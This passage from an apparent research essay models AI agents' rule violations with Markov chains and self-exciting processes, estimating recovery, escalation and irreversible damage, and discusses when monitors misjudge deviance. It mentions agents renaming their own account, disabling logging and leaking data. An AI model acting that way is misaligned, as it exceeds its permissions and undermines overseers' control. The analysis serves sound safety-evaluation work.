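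Suppose a compliant agent finishes its task with probability 0.02 at each step and the other values are unchanged, so that it stays compliant with probability 0.95. Inverting the new matrix gives 40 expected compliant steps and 4 expected deviant steps for an agent that starts out compliant. Multiplying each by the chance of leaving through the corresponding exit gives the absorption probabilities:

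- completed: 40 × 0.02 = 80%
- failed: 4 × 0.05 = 20%

If the agent starts deviant, the chance of failure rises to one in three. Irreversible failure is no longer certain, because the agent only has to avoid it until the work is done.

The fundamental matrix also gives a quick estimate of the effect of a small change. Suppose a new safeguard lowers q from 0.03 to 0.02. The agent makes 40 compliant steps on average, the safeguard keeps it compliant after one more of every hundred such steps, and a compliant agent's chance of completing the task is 13.3 percentage points higher than a deviant agent's. Multiplying these (40 × 0.01 × 13.3) predicts that the chance of completing the task will rise by 5.3 points. Recalculating the whole chain gives 5.7, because the safeguard also changes the number of compliant steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using this approximation to decide which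 changes are worth a new benchmark run, not as a substitute for the run.

### When is a deviation final?

The matrix does not define what counts as deviant or as failed. That choice depends on the rule and the harm it is meant to prevent.

Setting r to zero and dropping the third state makes deviance absorbing. Wang and colleagues' definition of policy-compliant completion has this form, since it requires every action in the run to be authorised, and nothing the agent does after an unauthorised action can make the run compliant again. The probability of deviance by step T is then 1 − (1 − q)^T, the same as in the independent baseline. This model suits a rule whose first breach does the damage, such as a ban on disclosing medical records. It cannot describe escalation, because it treats an agent that immediately reports and repairs its breach the same as one that goes on breaking rules for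 a hundred steps.

A recoverable deviant state suits harm that grows with the time spent in that state, or that comes only with a later breakdown. An agent that turns off logging for ten steps does more harm than one that turns it off for two, and turning it back on ends the deviation. The model assumes that the return to compliance is complete. If the agent copied a password while deviant and still has it, classifying the agent as compliant because it has stopped breaking rules would understate its chance of doing further damage.

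The run in which the agent renamed its own account to "Alex Turner" can be coded in three ways, which imply very different recovery probabilities. If deviance is absorbing, the run fails at the renaming. If deviance is recoverable, the agent stays deviant from then on because it never restored the account's name, even though it broke no other rule. It could have returned to the compliant state at any point by changing the name back. If the agent's latest action defines the state, the agent returns to compliance at the very next step.

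Whether a breach is irreversible also depends on the environment. Wang and colleagues note that a test database can be reset, but a sent message cannot be taken back. The same command may have a b of zero in a sandbox and a large b in live use, so a value of b measured in testing may not hold after deployment. Attempts at recovery can also increase b. Wang and colleagues cite *UndoBench*, a test of how agents recover from tool faults, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. These are errors rather than violations, but they show that an agent can make damage permanent while trying to undo it.

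In a third design, the agent's risk level can rise but never fall. For example, an agent might read confidential data, then gain access to an outgoing channel, then send the data out. It can't unread the data, so a model might keep it at the higher level even if it behaves faultlessly afterwards. An agent can reach the lower levels without breaking any rules, because they measure how much harm it could do, and an authorised step can increase that.

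If the agent climbs the three rungs with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 per step, it needs 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 steps on average to reach the top. The chance of getting there within ten steps is 6.5%, compared with 25% for a constant hazard with the same mean. Short tests will therefore make such an agent look safer than it is over a long run. The ladder also allows only upward moves, so a good fit to recorded runs would show how fast agents climb, but it wouldn't be evidence that they rarely come down unless the analyst had also tried a model in which they can.

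### Deviance that an observer cannot see

The model so far assumes that the agent's state is known. Usually observers see only its actions, and an agent pursuing a forbidden plan may take many permitted steps. Communications engineers faced a similar problem with telephone lines, on which transmission errors came in bursts separated by long error-free stretches. Edgar Gilbert's 1960 model has a good state without errors and a bad state in which each digit has some chance of being wrong. E. O. Elliott's 1963 extension also allows occasional errors in the good state. The receiver sees the errors but not the state, which makes this an early example of a hidden Markov model.

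In a model of an agent, the deviant state makes a violation more likely at each step, but not certain. Suppose q = 0.02 and r = 0.1 as before, and the agent breaks a rule with probability 0.1% per step when compliant and 30% when deviant. It is then deviant a sixth of the time, and its average violation rate is 5.1% per step. If the agent breaks a rule, there is a 98% chance that it was deviant at that step, so the chance of another violation at the next step is 27%. This chance falls back towards the average, reaching 12% ten steps after the first violation and 7% after twenty, where both figures average over whatever happens in between.

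A self-exciting process with an exponential kernel would produce a decline of the same shape, but in the hidden-state model no violation causes another. A violation only reveals the state that the agent was already in. If a safeguard blocks one violation and changes nothing else about the agent, later risk falls in the self-exciting process because the blocked violation can't trigger others, but it stays the same in the hidden-state model because the agent is still deviant.

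The models also differ in how they treat a second violation right after the first. A linear self-exciting process adds another full jump to the intensity. In the hidden-state example, the chance of a further violation rises only from 26.6% to 27.0%, because the first violation had already shown which state the agent was in. The difference is smaller if there are several hidden states with different violation rates, because a second or third violation then suggests that the agent is in a state with a higher rate.

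An observer can also update the probability that the agent is deviant after a clean step, meaning one without a violation. The observer multiplies that probability by the chance that a deviant agent takes a clean step (70%), multiplies the probability that the agent is compliant by the chance that a compliant agent does (99.9%), and rescales the two results to sum to 1. The observer then applies the transition probabilities to get the probabilities for the next step. In the example, the probability that the agent is deviant falls from 98% at the violation to 30% after five consecutive clean steps and 7% after ten. If a monitor stood down after the first clean step, there would still be an 84% chance that the agent was deviant.

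Treating visible violations as the hidden state badly distorts the estimates. If an analyst labels a step deviant only when it breaks a rule, the example agent will appear to recover after 73% of its violations, although the true value of r is 10%. Its deviant spells will appear to last 1.4 steps on average instead of 10, and its entry probability will appear to be almost 4% instead of 2%.

Wang and colleagues' annotations suggest that this problem is real, at least for errors. In 34 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs they examined, some response followed the error, usually a new plan or a retry. Four of these responses removed part of the underlying fault, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error, so the same loop came back in another form. Someone watching only the actions could have counted a recovery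 and a new error each time. These figures can't be used to estimate r for agents in general, because a language model made the annotations and the sample contains only failed runs.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* avoids hidden states by grouping steps by observable features, such as the type of tool, whether the call is a retry, and any error code. The resulting states include "plan", "tool call" and "retry". According to the paper, the chain isn't meant to recover every hidden state of the agent or its environment. An agent can make a tool call in either the compliant or the deviant state, so a chain that doesn't distinguish between the two can't estimate how often the agent returns to compliance.

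### Longer memory

If the present state is not enough to predict the next one, a model can include more of the past in the state. A second-order chain conditions on the last two states, and treating each pair as a single state turns it back into an ordinary chain. With two basic states, compliant and deviant, there are four pairs, so an agent that has just returned to compliance can have a different chance of deviating than one that has been compliant for two steps.

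Adding a few well-chosen states is often more useful than tracking a longer history. Suppose an agent that returns from deviance first enters a "recently returned" state. From there, at each step, it relapses with probability 0.1, settles with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is. A settled agent deviates with probability 0.02, and a deviant one returns with probability 0.1, as before. The long-run deviant share rises from 17% to 25%, entirely because of relapses.

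If a first violation raises the risk permanently, the model can use two compliant states, one for agents that have never deviated and one for those that have, with a higher q in the second. This is the simplest Markov form of state dependence. The chain can also represent heterogeneity if each state carries a label, fixed at the start, that marks the run as low-risk or high-risk. Because the label is hidden, the recorded runs may not be enough to tell which of the two enlarged chains is right.

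The chance of leaving a state can also depend on how long the agent has been in it. An agent might quickly correct a fresh mistake but find it hard to abandon a plan it has been following for an hour. A semi-Markov chain models this dependence directly. Splitting the deviant state into stages gives a similar effect in an ordinary Markov chain.

For example, suppose a newly deviant agent has a 0.3 probability per step of returning and a 0.1 probability of becoming entrenched, while an entrenched agent has a 0.02 probability per step of returning. Three quarters of deviant spells end without entrenchment. The median spell lasts three steps, but the mean is 15 because the quarter that become entrenched last another 50 steps on average. A single return probability fitted to the mean would be 1/15, which is far too low for new deviations and more than three times too high for entrenched ones.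 Stages can also make spell lengths more regular. If the agent has to go through several stages before returning, such as noticing the breach, undoing it and checking the result, very short spells are impossible.

Each addition to the chain means more data is needed to estimate it. A chain with six behavioural states and two endings has 42 free transition probabilities. Its second-order version has about 250, many of them for pairs of states that rarely occur. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses between the two with the Akaike information criterion, which favours the second-order chain only if its better fit to the data outweighs a penalty for its extra parameters.

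The paper tried this on simulated runs, where the right answer was known. It generated 15 sets of runs from a second-order process and fitted first-order chains to them. A test that compared only the predicted and observed times to success rejected none of the 15 chains, while the Akaike criterion rejected all of them. A chain can thus reproduce how long successful runs take and still be wrong about how one step depends on those before it. Anyone who uses a chain to study escalation needs it to get that dependence right.

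## What do the two models predict about cumulative risk over a long run?

To compare the two models, suppose that in both, a run begins without violations and the chance of a first violation is 1% per step. In the self-exciting version, μ = 0.01 and β = 0.2, and the branching ratio n is either 0.5 or 0.8. In the Markov version, the agent becomes deviant with probability q = 0.01, returns to compliance with probability r = 0.2, and breaks a rule at every deviant step. Its deviant spells contain five violations on average, the same as a cluster at n = 0.8. In every version, one violation in ten does irreversible damage, and the violation count includes any that follow the damage.

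| Curve | Steps | Independent | Self-exciting, n = 0.5 | Self-exciting, n = 0.8 | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| | 50 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| | 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Expected violations | 10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| | 50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| | 100 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Irreversible damage | 10 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
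| | 50 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 11% | 15% |
| | 100 | 9.5% | 16% | 23% | 29% |

These figures, like all the numerical examples below, are computed from assumed values. Nobody has measured them on an agent.

### The first violation

The first-violation curve is the same in every column because excitation starts only after the first violation. In the self-exciting process, the probability of a run with no violations is exp(−μT), whatever the branching ratio. For μ = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 37%. Zhu uses the same formula for processes that explode in finite time, since the chance of no event by time t still depends only on the intensity at the start.

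This result applies to the first violation of any kind, provided that only violations excite violations, but not to the first violation of a particular rule. If reading a forbidden file makes an agent more likely to lie about it later, excitation makes the first lie come sooner. Errors could also make the first violation come sooner. If a failed command makes an agent more likely to bypass a restriction, the hazard of a first violation rises during the run, and in a model fitted to violations alone, that rise would appear as a changing baseline.

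An analyst can use the unchanged curve to check for clustering. If 37% of 100-step runs contain no violation, independence implies an average of one violation per run. An average of four would show that violations cluster, but not that one violation causes another. The same two figures would result from a mix of two kinds of run, where 63% average 6.3 violations and the rest never have any.

### How many violations

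Excitation shows most clearly in the expected count. At n = 0.8, about one cluster starts in 100 steps, and a complete cluster contains five violations on average. The expected count is 4.0 rather than five because some violations would come after the run ends. Counting indirect triggering, a triggered violation comes an average of 25 steps after its cluster starts, so clusters that start late in a run are often cut short.

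A cluster's duration has to be derived separately from its size, and *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes* (Daw, 2022) describes this as a much more elusive problem. For an exponential kernel, the paper shows that the duration has the same distribution as a random sum of exponential waiting times. In the example with n = 0.8, about 18% of clusters last longer than 20 steps and about 5% last longer than 50.

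The expected number of violations depends on how fast the kernel fades as well as on its total. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) recommends writing the kernel as the branching ratio times a probability density, which separates the number of violations that one violation triggers from their timing. If n stays at 0.8 but the kernel fades ten times more slowly, with β = 0.02, the expected count in the first 100 steps drops from 4.0 to 1.7, close to the 1.0 of an agent without excitation. Over 1,000 steps, the expected count is 40 with the slow kernel, 49 with the fast one and 10 without excitation. An agent whose violations trigger others slowly can therefore look nearly independent in runs of 100 steps but break rules four times as often as independence predicts over 1,000.

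The number of violations also varies more between runs if the agent is self-exciting. *Hawkes Processes* (Laub, Taimre and Pollett, 2015) gives the variance of the count in a long run as approximately μT/(1 − n)³. With n = 0.8, a 2,000-step run has about 100 violations on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If violations were independent and equally frequent, the standard deviation would be 10. For the Markov agent, the mean is 95 and the standard deviation is 28. Its spells have the same average size as the self-exciting agent's clusters but vary less in size, and only 1.4% reach twenty violations, compared with about 5% of clusters. An operator who plans for the average number of violations will be wrong by a larger margin if the agent is self-exciting.

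### The same number of violations, bunched together

Among agents with the same baseline, clustering adds violations, so it looks purely harmful. When only an agent's violation rate per step is known, it is natural to compare agents with the same expected number of violations, and in that comparison clustering does not add to the expected total.

For 100-step runs to average one violation, the self-exciting model's baseline has to fall to 0.0053 at n = 0.5 and to 0.0025 at n = 0.8. The share of runs with any violation is then 41% and 22%, respectively, compared with 63% under independence. The Markov agent's share is 19% when its entry probability is lowered to give the same average, which is close to the 22% at n = 0.8. However, runs with any violation average 4.5 violations at n = 0.8, compared with 1.6 under independence.

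Two evaluators could therefore rank the same pair of agents differently. Suppose agent A has a 0.8% chance of a violation at each step, independent of earlier steps, and agent B has n = 0.8 and a baseline of 0.25%. Over 100 steps, A averages 0.8 violations and B averages 1.0, but 55% of A's runs contain a violation, compared with 22% of B's. A is the better agent if the damage adds up with each violation, but B is better if a single violation makes the output unusable, for instance because a court would reject evidence gathered without authorisation.

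### Irreversible damage within a cluster

The irreversible-failure curve lies between these two cases, because only the first irreversible violation in a run counts toward it. To calculate the curve for the self-exciting process, let G be the probability that a complete cluster contains no irreversible violation. The violation that starts the cluster must be reversible, which has probability 0.9. Each violation it triggers starts a smaller cluster of its own, and these clusters must also contain no irreversible violations.

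The number of directly triggered violations is Poisson with mean 0.8. Each of them leads to irreversible damage, by itself or through its successors, with probability 1 − G. The number that do so is then also Poisson, with mean 0.8(1 − G), and the probability that there are none is exp(−0.8(1 − G)). Therefore

G = 0.9·exp(0.8(G − 1)).

The only solution between 0 and 1 is G ≈ 0.72, so a cluster has about a 28% chance of containing an irreversible violation. Solving the equation by repeated substitution shows how this risk builds up. The first violation alone has a 10% chance of being irreversible. Including the violations it triggers directly raises the risk to 17%, and the next generation raises it to 21%.

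Clusters average five violations but carry only a 28% risk of irreversible damage, compared with 41% for five separate violations, because cluster sizes vary so much. Almost half of all clusters consist of one violation and carry a 10% risk, while clusters of ten or more have far more violations than it takes to make damage likely. These large clusters contain more than half of all violations but make up only 36% of the clusters with irreversible damage. The Markov agent's spells vary less in size, and 36% of them contain an irreversible violation. This is the main reason its failure curve is higher in the table.

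A fixed-length run also ends before some clusters do. Zhu derives the equation for this case by replacing G with a function of the time since the cluster began. Solving it for 100 steps gives the 23% in the table, compared with 9.5% for an agent with the same baseline and no excitation.

If the expected number of violations is held at one instead, clustering lowers the risk of irreversible damage from 9.5% to 6%, a much smaller reduction than the fall from 63% to 22% in the share of runs with any violation. The rarer irreversible violations are, the more closely the risk of irreversible damage follows the expected number of violations. If only one violation in a hundred is irreversible, a cluster at n = 0.8 has a 4.5% chance of containing one, close to the 5% found by multiplying 1% by the average cluster size of five. A safety team can therefore estimate the risk of rare permanent damage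 well from the expected number of violations, but the same method gives too high an estimate when such damage is common.

### A failure hazard that rises and levels off

The failure hazard of the three-state chain rises much further if the agent never recovers. Wang and colleagues include this case for errors, but the arithmetic is the same for violations. With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0, the probability that a run has not failed by step t is

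2.5 × 0.97^t − 1.5 × 0.95^t.

| Step | Deviant share of surviving runs just before the step | Failure hazard at the step | Runs failed by the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 50 | 49% | 2.4% | 57% |
| 100 | 57% | 2.8% | 89% |

Only deviant agents can fail, so the hazard is always 5% of the deviant share. That share grows as compliant agents deviate and shrinks as failures remove deviant agents from the surviving group. The two effects balance when 60% of the survivors are deviant, and the hazard then stays at 3% per step. Without recovery, the hazard levels off at the smaller of q and b, because a run has to pass through both stages and the slower one limits the rate.

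A self-exciting process also produces a hazard that rises and then levels off. For n = 0.8, when one violation in ten is irreversible, the hazard of irreversible damage starts at 0.1% per step and levels off at 0.28%. It rises because an irreversible violation at the start of the run has to be the first in its cluster, while a later one can also come from a cluster that began earlier. For the Markov agent in the first table, the hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.35%. We therefore cannot tell which of the two models is right from a failure hazard that rises and levels off.

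### Extrapolating from short tests

Suppose a developer tests the chain without recovery in runs of ten steps, and about 94.5% of the runs survive. If the developer assumes a constant hazard, the predicted survival at step 100 is 0.945^10, or 57%, but the true figure is 11%.

Longer tests reduce the mistake but don't remove it. Extrapolating from 20-step runs gives 37% survival at step 100, and extrapolating from 50-step runs gives 18%. Using the highest hazard seen in the short test also overestimates survival. If the hazard stayed at its step-10 value of 1.0% for the remaining 90 steps, 38% of runs would survive.

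The failure rate already rises within the first ten steps, but a developer needs many runs to see it. In 1,000 runs, about 14 failures occur in steps 1 to 5 and 41 in steps 6 to 10. In 100 runs, the counts are about one and four, a difference that could easily be chance. Recording intermediate deviations gives the developer much better evidence, since 26% of agents have deviated by step 10 but only 5% have failed. The developer can then estimate q and b separately and use the chain to predict survival beyond the length of the test, assuming q and b stay the same in longer runs.

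For a self-exciting agent, extrapolating from short runs accurately predicts the chance of at least one violation but underestimates the number of violations and the chance of irreversible damage. With n = 0.8, about 9.5% of ten-step runs contain a violation, and assuming a constant hazard correctly gives 63% by step 100. The expected count in ten steps is 0.17, so a linear extrapolation gives 1.7 violations by step 100, less than half the model's 4.0. For irreversible damage, a constant hazard gives 14% instead of 23%. A developer who checked only the first-violation forecast would find it accurate and might wrongly trust the other two.

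Clustering also makes a single long test less informative. In a run of 1,000 steps, the same self-exciting agent has about 49 violations on average, but the chance that it has ten or fewer is about 4%. For independent violations with a mean of 50, this chance is less than one in a hundred billion. A theorem from *Large deviations of Poisson cluster processes* (2007), which Zhu restates, gives the rate at which such misleadingly low counts become rarer as tests get longer. In a test of T steps, the probability of seeing at most a fifth of the true violation rate shrinks roughly like exp(−0.0021T) for the self-exciting agent and exp(−0.024T) for the independent one. A test of the self-exciting agent therefore has to be about eleven times as long to make such a result equally unlikely.

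### When the two models agree

The association between one violation and the next can fade in exactly the same way in both models. For a self-exciting process with an exponential kernel that has been running for a long time, Laub and colleagues give a covariance between violations that fades as exp(−(β − α)u) with the lag u. With μ = 0.01, β = 0.2 and n = 0.5, the violation rate u steps after a violation is, on average,

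0.02 + 0.15·exp(−0.1u).

This average includes any violations in between. It is 16% after one step, 8% after ten and 4% after twenty, and it approaches the overall rate of 2%.

A Markov chain with a hidden deviant state can match this at every whole number of steps if the agent enters the deviant state with probability 0.011, leaves it with probability 0.084, and breaks a rule on 17% of its deviant steps and never on compliant ones. Its correlations then shrink at each step by a factor of 1 − 0.011 − 0.084 = 0.905, or about exp(−0.1). An analyst who plotted only how often violations follow one another at each lag couldn't tell the two agents apart.

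Recovery in the chain corresponds to β − α in the self-exciting model, rather than to the kernel's decay rate β, because triggered violations keep the risk high after the effect of the first has faded. In the example, the kernel decays at a rate of 0.2 per step, which gives a time constant of 5 steps, whereas deviant spells in the matching chain last 12 steps on average. An analyst who treated the decay rate as a recovery probability would think that the agent recovers more than twice as fast as it does in the matching chain. When the branching ratio is close to 1, β − α is close to zero and the association between violations barely fades, as in a chain whose agent hardly ever changes state.

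The two agents have different first-violation curves even with identical correlations. Starting from a clean run, the self-exciting agent has a 9.5% chance of a violation within ten steps and a 63% chance within 100, compared with 5.4% and 53% for the matching chain. The agent in the chain has to deviate before it can break a rule, so its first-violation hazard rises from 0.2% per step to about 0.8%, while the self-exciting agent's stays at 1%. The expected numbers of violations by step 100 are much closer, at 1.9 and 1.8. We therefore need to look at how runs begin, as well as what follows a violation, to distinguish the models. A hazard that rises before the first violation would be evidence against the simple self-exciting model, unless the task becomes more tempting or difficult along the way.

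### What carries the memory

The two models differ in how a period without violations affects later risk. In a self-exciting process, each violation raises the risk of further violations, but this effect fades with time. At β = 0.2, after 20 steps without a violation, an agent's risk is almost back to its level before the earlier violations.

In a Markov chain, past violations affect future risk only through the agent's current state, and a quiet period is only evidence that the state may have changed. Suppose a deviant agent returns to compliance with probability 0.01 per step and breaks a rule on 5% of its deviant steps, while a compliant agent never breaks one. After a violation and 20 steps without another, there is about a 71% chance that the agent is still deviant. The evidence is weak because a deviant agent would often go 20 steps without a violation.

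In a simulation by Yan and colleagues, a trained policy decides when a human takes over from an AI agent and when the agent may resume. While the human is in control and no incidents occur, the effect of past incidents fades, and the policy checks less and becomes more likely to hand back control. The share of time the human is in control depends strongly on excitation, which is how much each incident raises the chance of further incidents. When the agent starts in control, that share is 0.9% at half the standard excitation, 46% at the standard level and 74% at one and a half times that level.

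The incidents in this simulation represent errors, and the simulator assumes both the fading and the benefit of human checking. After a lasting breach, such as a changed permission setting, the same policy would hand back control too early, so a supervisor should inspect the setting instead of waiting.

### Runaway growth or a ceiling

The two models disagree most about long runs when the branching ratio is 1 or more. With n = 1 and β = 0.2, the expected number of violations is 3 by step 50, 11 by step 100 and 42 by step 200, and it eventually grows with the square of the run's length, T. Zhu proves that the count divided by T² approaches a random limit rather than a fixed number. Two long runs of the same agent can therefore have persistently different totals, which an observer might mistake for a difference between agents.

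With n = 1.2, the expected number of violations is 7 by step 50 and 75 by step 100. By step 200, the uncapped model predicts over 4,000. Capping the probabilities keeps the long-run share of violating steps at or below about 35%.

A Markov chain can't run away in this sense, because its agent is either deviant or not at each step. In a two-state chain with persistent deviance, the average violation rate rises fastest at the start of a run and then levels off. In a self-exciting process, the rate also rises more and more slowly if n is below 1, but if n is above 1 it accelerates until the cap takes effect. An accelerating violation rate would therefore rule out the two-state chain, but it wouldn't prove runaway excitation, because a chain with several stages of deviance can also accelerate at first.

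The other two curves stay bounded even for the runaway agent. At n = 1.2, the chance of at least one violation by step 100 is still 63%. If one violation in ten is irreversible, the hazard of irreversible damage levels off at about 0.5% per step, less than twice its level at n = 0.8. This hazard can never exceed the baseline of 1%, because a run needs a first violation before it can have an irreversible one. Lowering the baseline therefore limits all three curves, while reducing excitation lowers the number of violations far more than the risk of irreversible damage and does not change the chance of at least one violation.

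## How much does the chance of recovery change the prediction?

Recovery shortens deviant spells, which leaves less time for irreversible failure. In the three-state chain, this effect has a simple formula. Let C be the average number of steps until irreversible failure for an agent that is compliant now, and D the same average for one that is deviant. Then

C = 1/q + D

D = 1/(r + b) + [r/(r + b)]·C

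As before, compliant stretches average 1/q steps and deviant spells 1/(r + b), and a spell ends in a return to compliance with probability r/(r + b). Solving the two equations gives

C = (q + r + b)/(qb) = 1/q + 1/b + r/(qb).

Without recovery, the agent takes an average of 1/q steps to deviate and another 1/b to fail. A recovery chance of r per step adds r/(qb) steps to that average. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, each percentage point of r adds about 6.7 steps.

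| Recovery probability r | Mean steps to failure | Runs surviving 100 steps | Runs surviving 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 11% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 87 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 120 | 44% | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 220 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 387 | 77% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 687 | 87% | 23% |

For the same q and b, Wang and colleagues report survival at 100 steps of about 0.1 without recovery and about 0.6 at r = 0.25, which agrees with the table. Their conclusion that long-run survival in the model depends mainly on r is too strong, because their comparison varies only r. Starting from r = 0.25, doubling r lengthens the mean time to failure by 76%, but halving b lengthens it by 85% and halving q by 91%.

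The last row shows the best recovery possible with b = 0.05, since r and b can't sum to more than 1. Every deviation then ends after a single step, but 77% of runs still fail within 1,000 steps. As long as b is above zero, recovery only delays failure.

If b is zero, the deviant state is never permanent, and the deviant share settles at q/(q + r), as in the two-state chain, which is 11% at r = 0.25 and 6% at r = 0.5. The number of deviant steps still grows with the length of the run, by about 11 per 100 steps at r = 0.25. If the agent breaks a rule whenever it enters the deviant state, 95% of runs contain a violation by step 100 for any r.

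### Short tests mislead less

Recovery also makes the failure hazard level off sooner. The hazard takes about 75 steps to reach 90% of its final level without recovery, but 7 steps at r = 0.25.

A ten-step test therefore predicts long runs better when recovery is possible. At r = 0.25, about 97% of runs survive ten steps. Assuming a constant hazard, that predicts 72% survival at step 100, and the true figure is 64%. At r = 0.5, the prediction is 81% and the true figure is 77%. Without recovery, the same method predicts 57%, but the true figure is 11%.

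However, the tester needs more runs because recovery makes early failures rarer. Of 1,000 ten-step runs, about 55 fail if recovery is impossible, 32 if r = 0.25 and 21 if r = 0.5.

### Incomplete recovery

The three-state chain assumes that recovery is complete. Adding a fourth state, "recovered", drops this assumption. The agent enters the recovered state from the deviant state with probability r and deviates again with probability q′ per step, which may differ from the q of an agent that has never deviated.

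An agent spends 1/b deviant steps on average before it fails, so it returns r/b times on average. Each return now gives it 1/q′ steps before the next deviation. The mean time to failure becomes

1/q + 1/b + (r/b)·(1/q′).

With r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the agent returns five times on average. If recovery is complete, each return lasts 33 steps on average and the overall mean is 220 steps. If q′ is 0.09, three times q, each return lasts 11 steps on average, the overall mean falls to 109, and survival at 100 steps falls from 64% to 43%. Recovery can also leave the agent more careful than before. With q′ = 0.01, the overall mean rises to 553 steps.

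Short tests barely detect incomplete recovery. With q′ = 0.09, 3.4% of runs fail within ten steps, compared with 3.2% when recovery is complete, because few runs have had time to deviate, recover and deviate again. Extrapolating from the 3.4% with a constant hazard gives 71% survival at step 100, but the true figure is 43%. To detect incomplete recovery, a tester has to compare how soon agents first deviate with how soon they deviate again after recovering.

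Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotouille*, counted repeated rule-breaking after recovery. Their agent, based on GPT-4o, prepared meals in a simulated kitchen. Its prompt stated the kitchen's rules, for instance that a station must hold only one item before the agent can use it. The researchers looked at failed runs in which breaking a rule was the main cause of failure:

| Tasks | Failed runs examined | Agent recovered | Agent later repeated the mistake |
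|---|---|---|---|
| Without waiting times | 17 | 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With cooking or filling times | 52 | 21 | 9 of 21 |

In these cases the agent broke stated rules, but the rules described how the simulator works rather than what the agent was authorised to do. Breaking one delayed the agent and caused no outside harm.

We can't tell from the counts whether q′ is higher or lower than q without knowing how many steps each agent took after recovering and the rate of first breaches in all runs, including successful ones. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted a repeat only if the agent attempted the same action at the same type of station, so breaking the same rule at a fryer instead of a cutting board didn't count. The tasks with waiting times use more kinds of station, so they offer more opportunities to break the rule. The agent's context held only the prompt, an example, and its reasoning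 and action from the previous step. A breach twenty steps earlier could therefore affect it only through the state of the kitchen, whereas agents that keep a long history might learn from the breach or imitate it.

### Recovery that becomes less likely with time

In the earlier example of entrenchment, a newly deviant agent returned to compliance with probability 0.3 per step and became entrenched with probability 0.1, while an entrenched agent returned with probability 0.02. If newly deviant and entrenched agents also fail with probability 0.05 per step, and compliant agents deviate with probability 0.03, a compliant agent takes 144 steps on average to fail.

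An analyst who assumed that every deviant agent returns with probability 0.3 would predict a mean time to failure of 253 steps. An analyst who watched each deviation for at most five steps would find 0.24 returns per deviant step and predict 213. Counting over complete spells gives 0.135 returns per deviant step, and with that rate the formula gives the correct 144. If b is constant, the mean time to failure depends on the average length of a spell but not on how the lengths vary. A tester therefore has to follow even long deviations to their end.

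As with task failures, a mix of easy and hard deviations can produce the same pattern even if no agent becomes entrenched, because agents correct the easy ones first. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary how long the agent has gone without correcting the same mistake.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to study errors. They ran six agents on long, multi-application desktop tasks and collected 619 failed runs. In each, they identified the earliest action that made the task fail and that the agent never undid. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The researchers then recreated the computer's state at several points after the error and let the same agent continue from there for up to 100 more steps. The agent received its earlier history but no warning that the history contained an error. The table shows the percentage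 of these states from which each agent completed the task in at least one of three attempts.

| Steps after the error | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 6.4 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Number of states, all six agents | 602 | 443 | 373 | 328 | 273 | 231 |

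The other two agents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B, completed about 1% of tasks when they resumed right after the error and none when they resumed later. Only EvoCUA-32B shows a fairly steady decline, while GPT 5.5's success rate hardly changes. Hu and colleagues emphasise the drop between 20 and 25 steps, when the agent can no longer see the screenshot of the original error because it sees only the 20 most recent ones. That mechanism is plausible, but the first three agents in the table all happened to do best at 20 steps, so a drop at the next point is weak evidence for it. The mix of errors also changes with the delay, because a run that ended twelve steps after its error can't provide a state at 15 steps.

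The same data suggest why recovery might at first become more likely. The median delay before an error became evident was 17 steps. An agent that has booked the wrong date may see no sign of the error until a later screen shows a conflict. Its recovery probability might rise when that evidence appears, then fall as more work depends on the mistake, so neither a constant r nor a steadily falling one would fit.

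### A correct step is not a repaired task

Measuring how often agents recover requires a sample that includes successful runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes them. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs on software engineering, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. The study therefore concerns errors rather than rule violations. Two annotators worked independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

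After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of cases. The share was 72% in software engineering but 19% in terminal tasks, which dominate the average because they made up about three quarters of all runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Tests can help a software agent find its mistake and confirm the repair, but many terminal tasks offer no such check. If this explanation is right, r, like b, depends on the environment as well as the agent.

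The 30.5% is the chance of eventually completing the task after a mistake, not a value of r, and it also depends on b and on how quickly the agent finishes. Suppose a compliant agent completes its task with probability 0.02 per step and deviates with probability 0.03. A 30.5% chance of success after a deviation is consistent with r = 0.055 if b is 0.05, and with r = 0.22 if b is 0.2. A study that reports only final outcomes therefore doesn't show whether an agent rarely recovers or recovers often but breaks down quickly.

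As in the hidden-state model, one correct step after an error doesn't prove that an agent has recovered. The agent can correctly list the contents of a folder while a file it needs is still wrong or missing. Step-by-step labels can therefore make recovery look faster than it is. After an incorrect step, the next one was correct 60% of the time in software engineering and 42% in terminal tasks. If these were recovery probabilities, error spells would last only 1.7 and 2.4 steps on average. Yet agents solved few of the terminal tasks in which they had made a mistake, and in 84% of all failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own.

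### Noticing an error and repairing it

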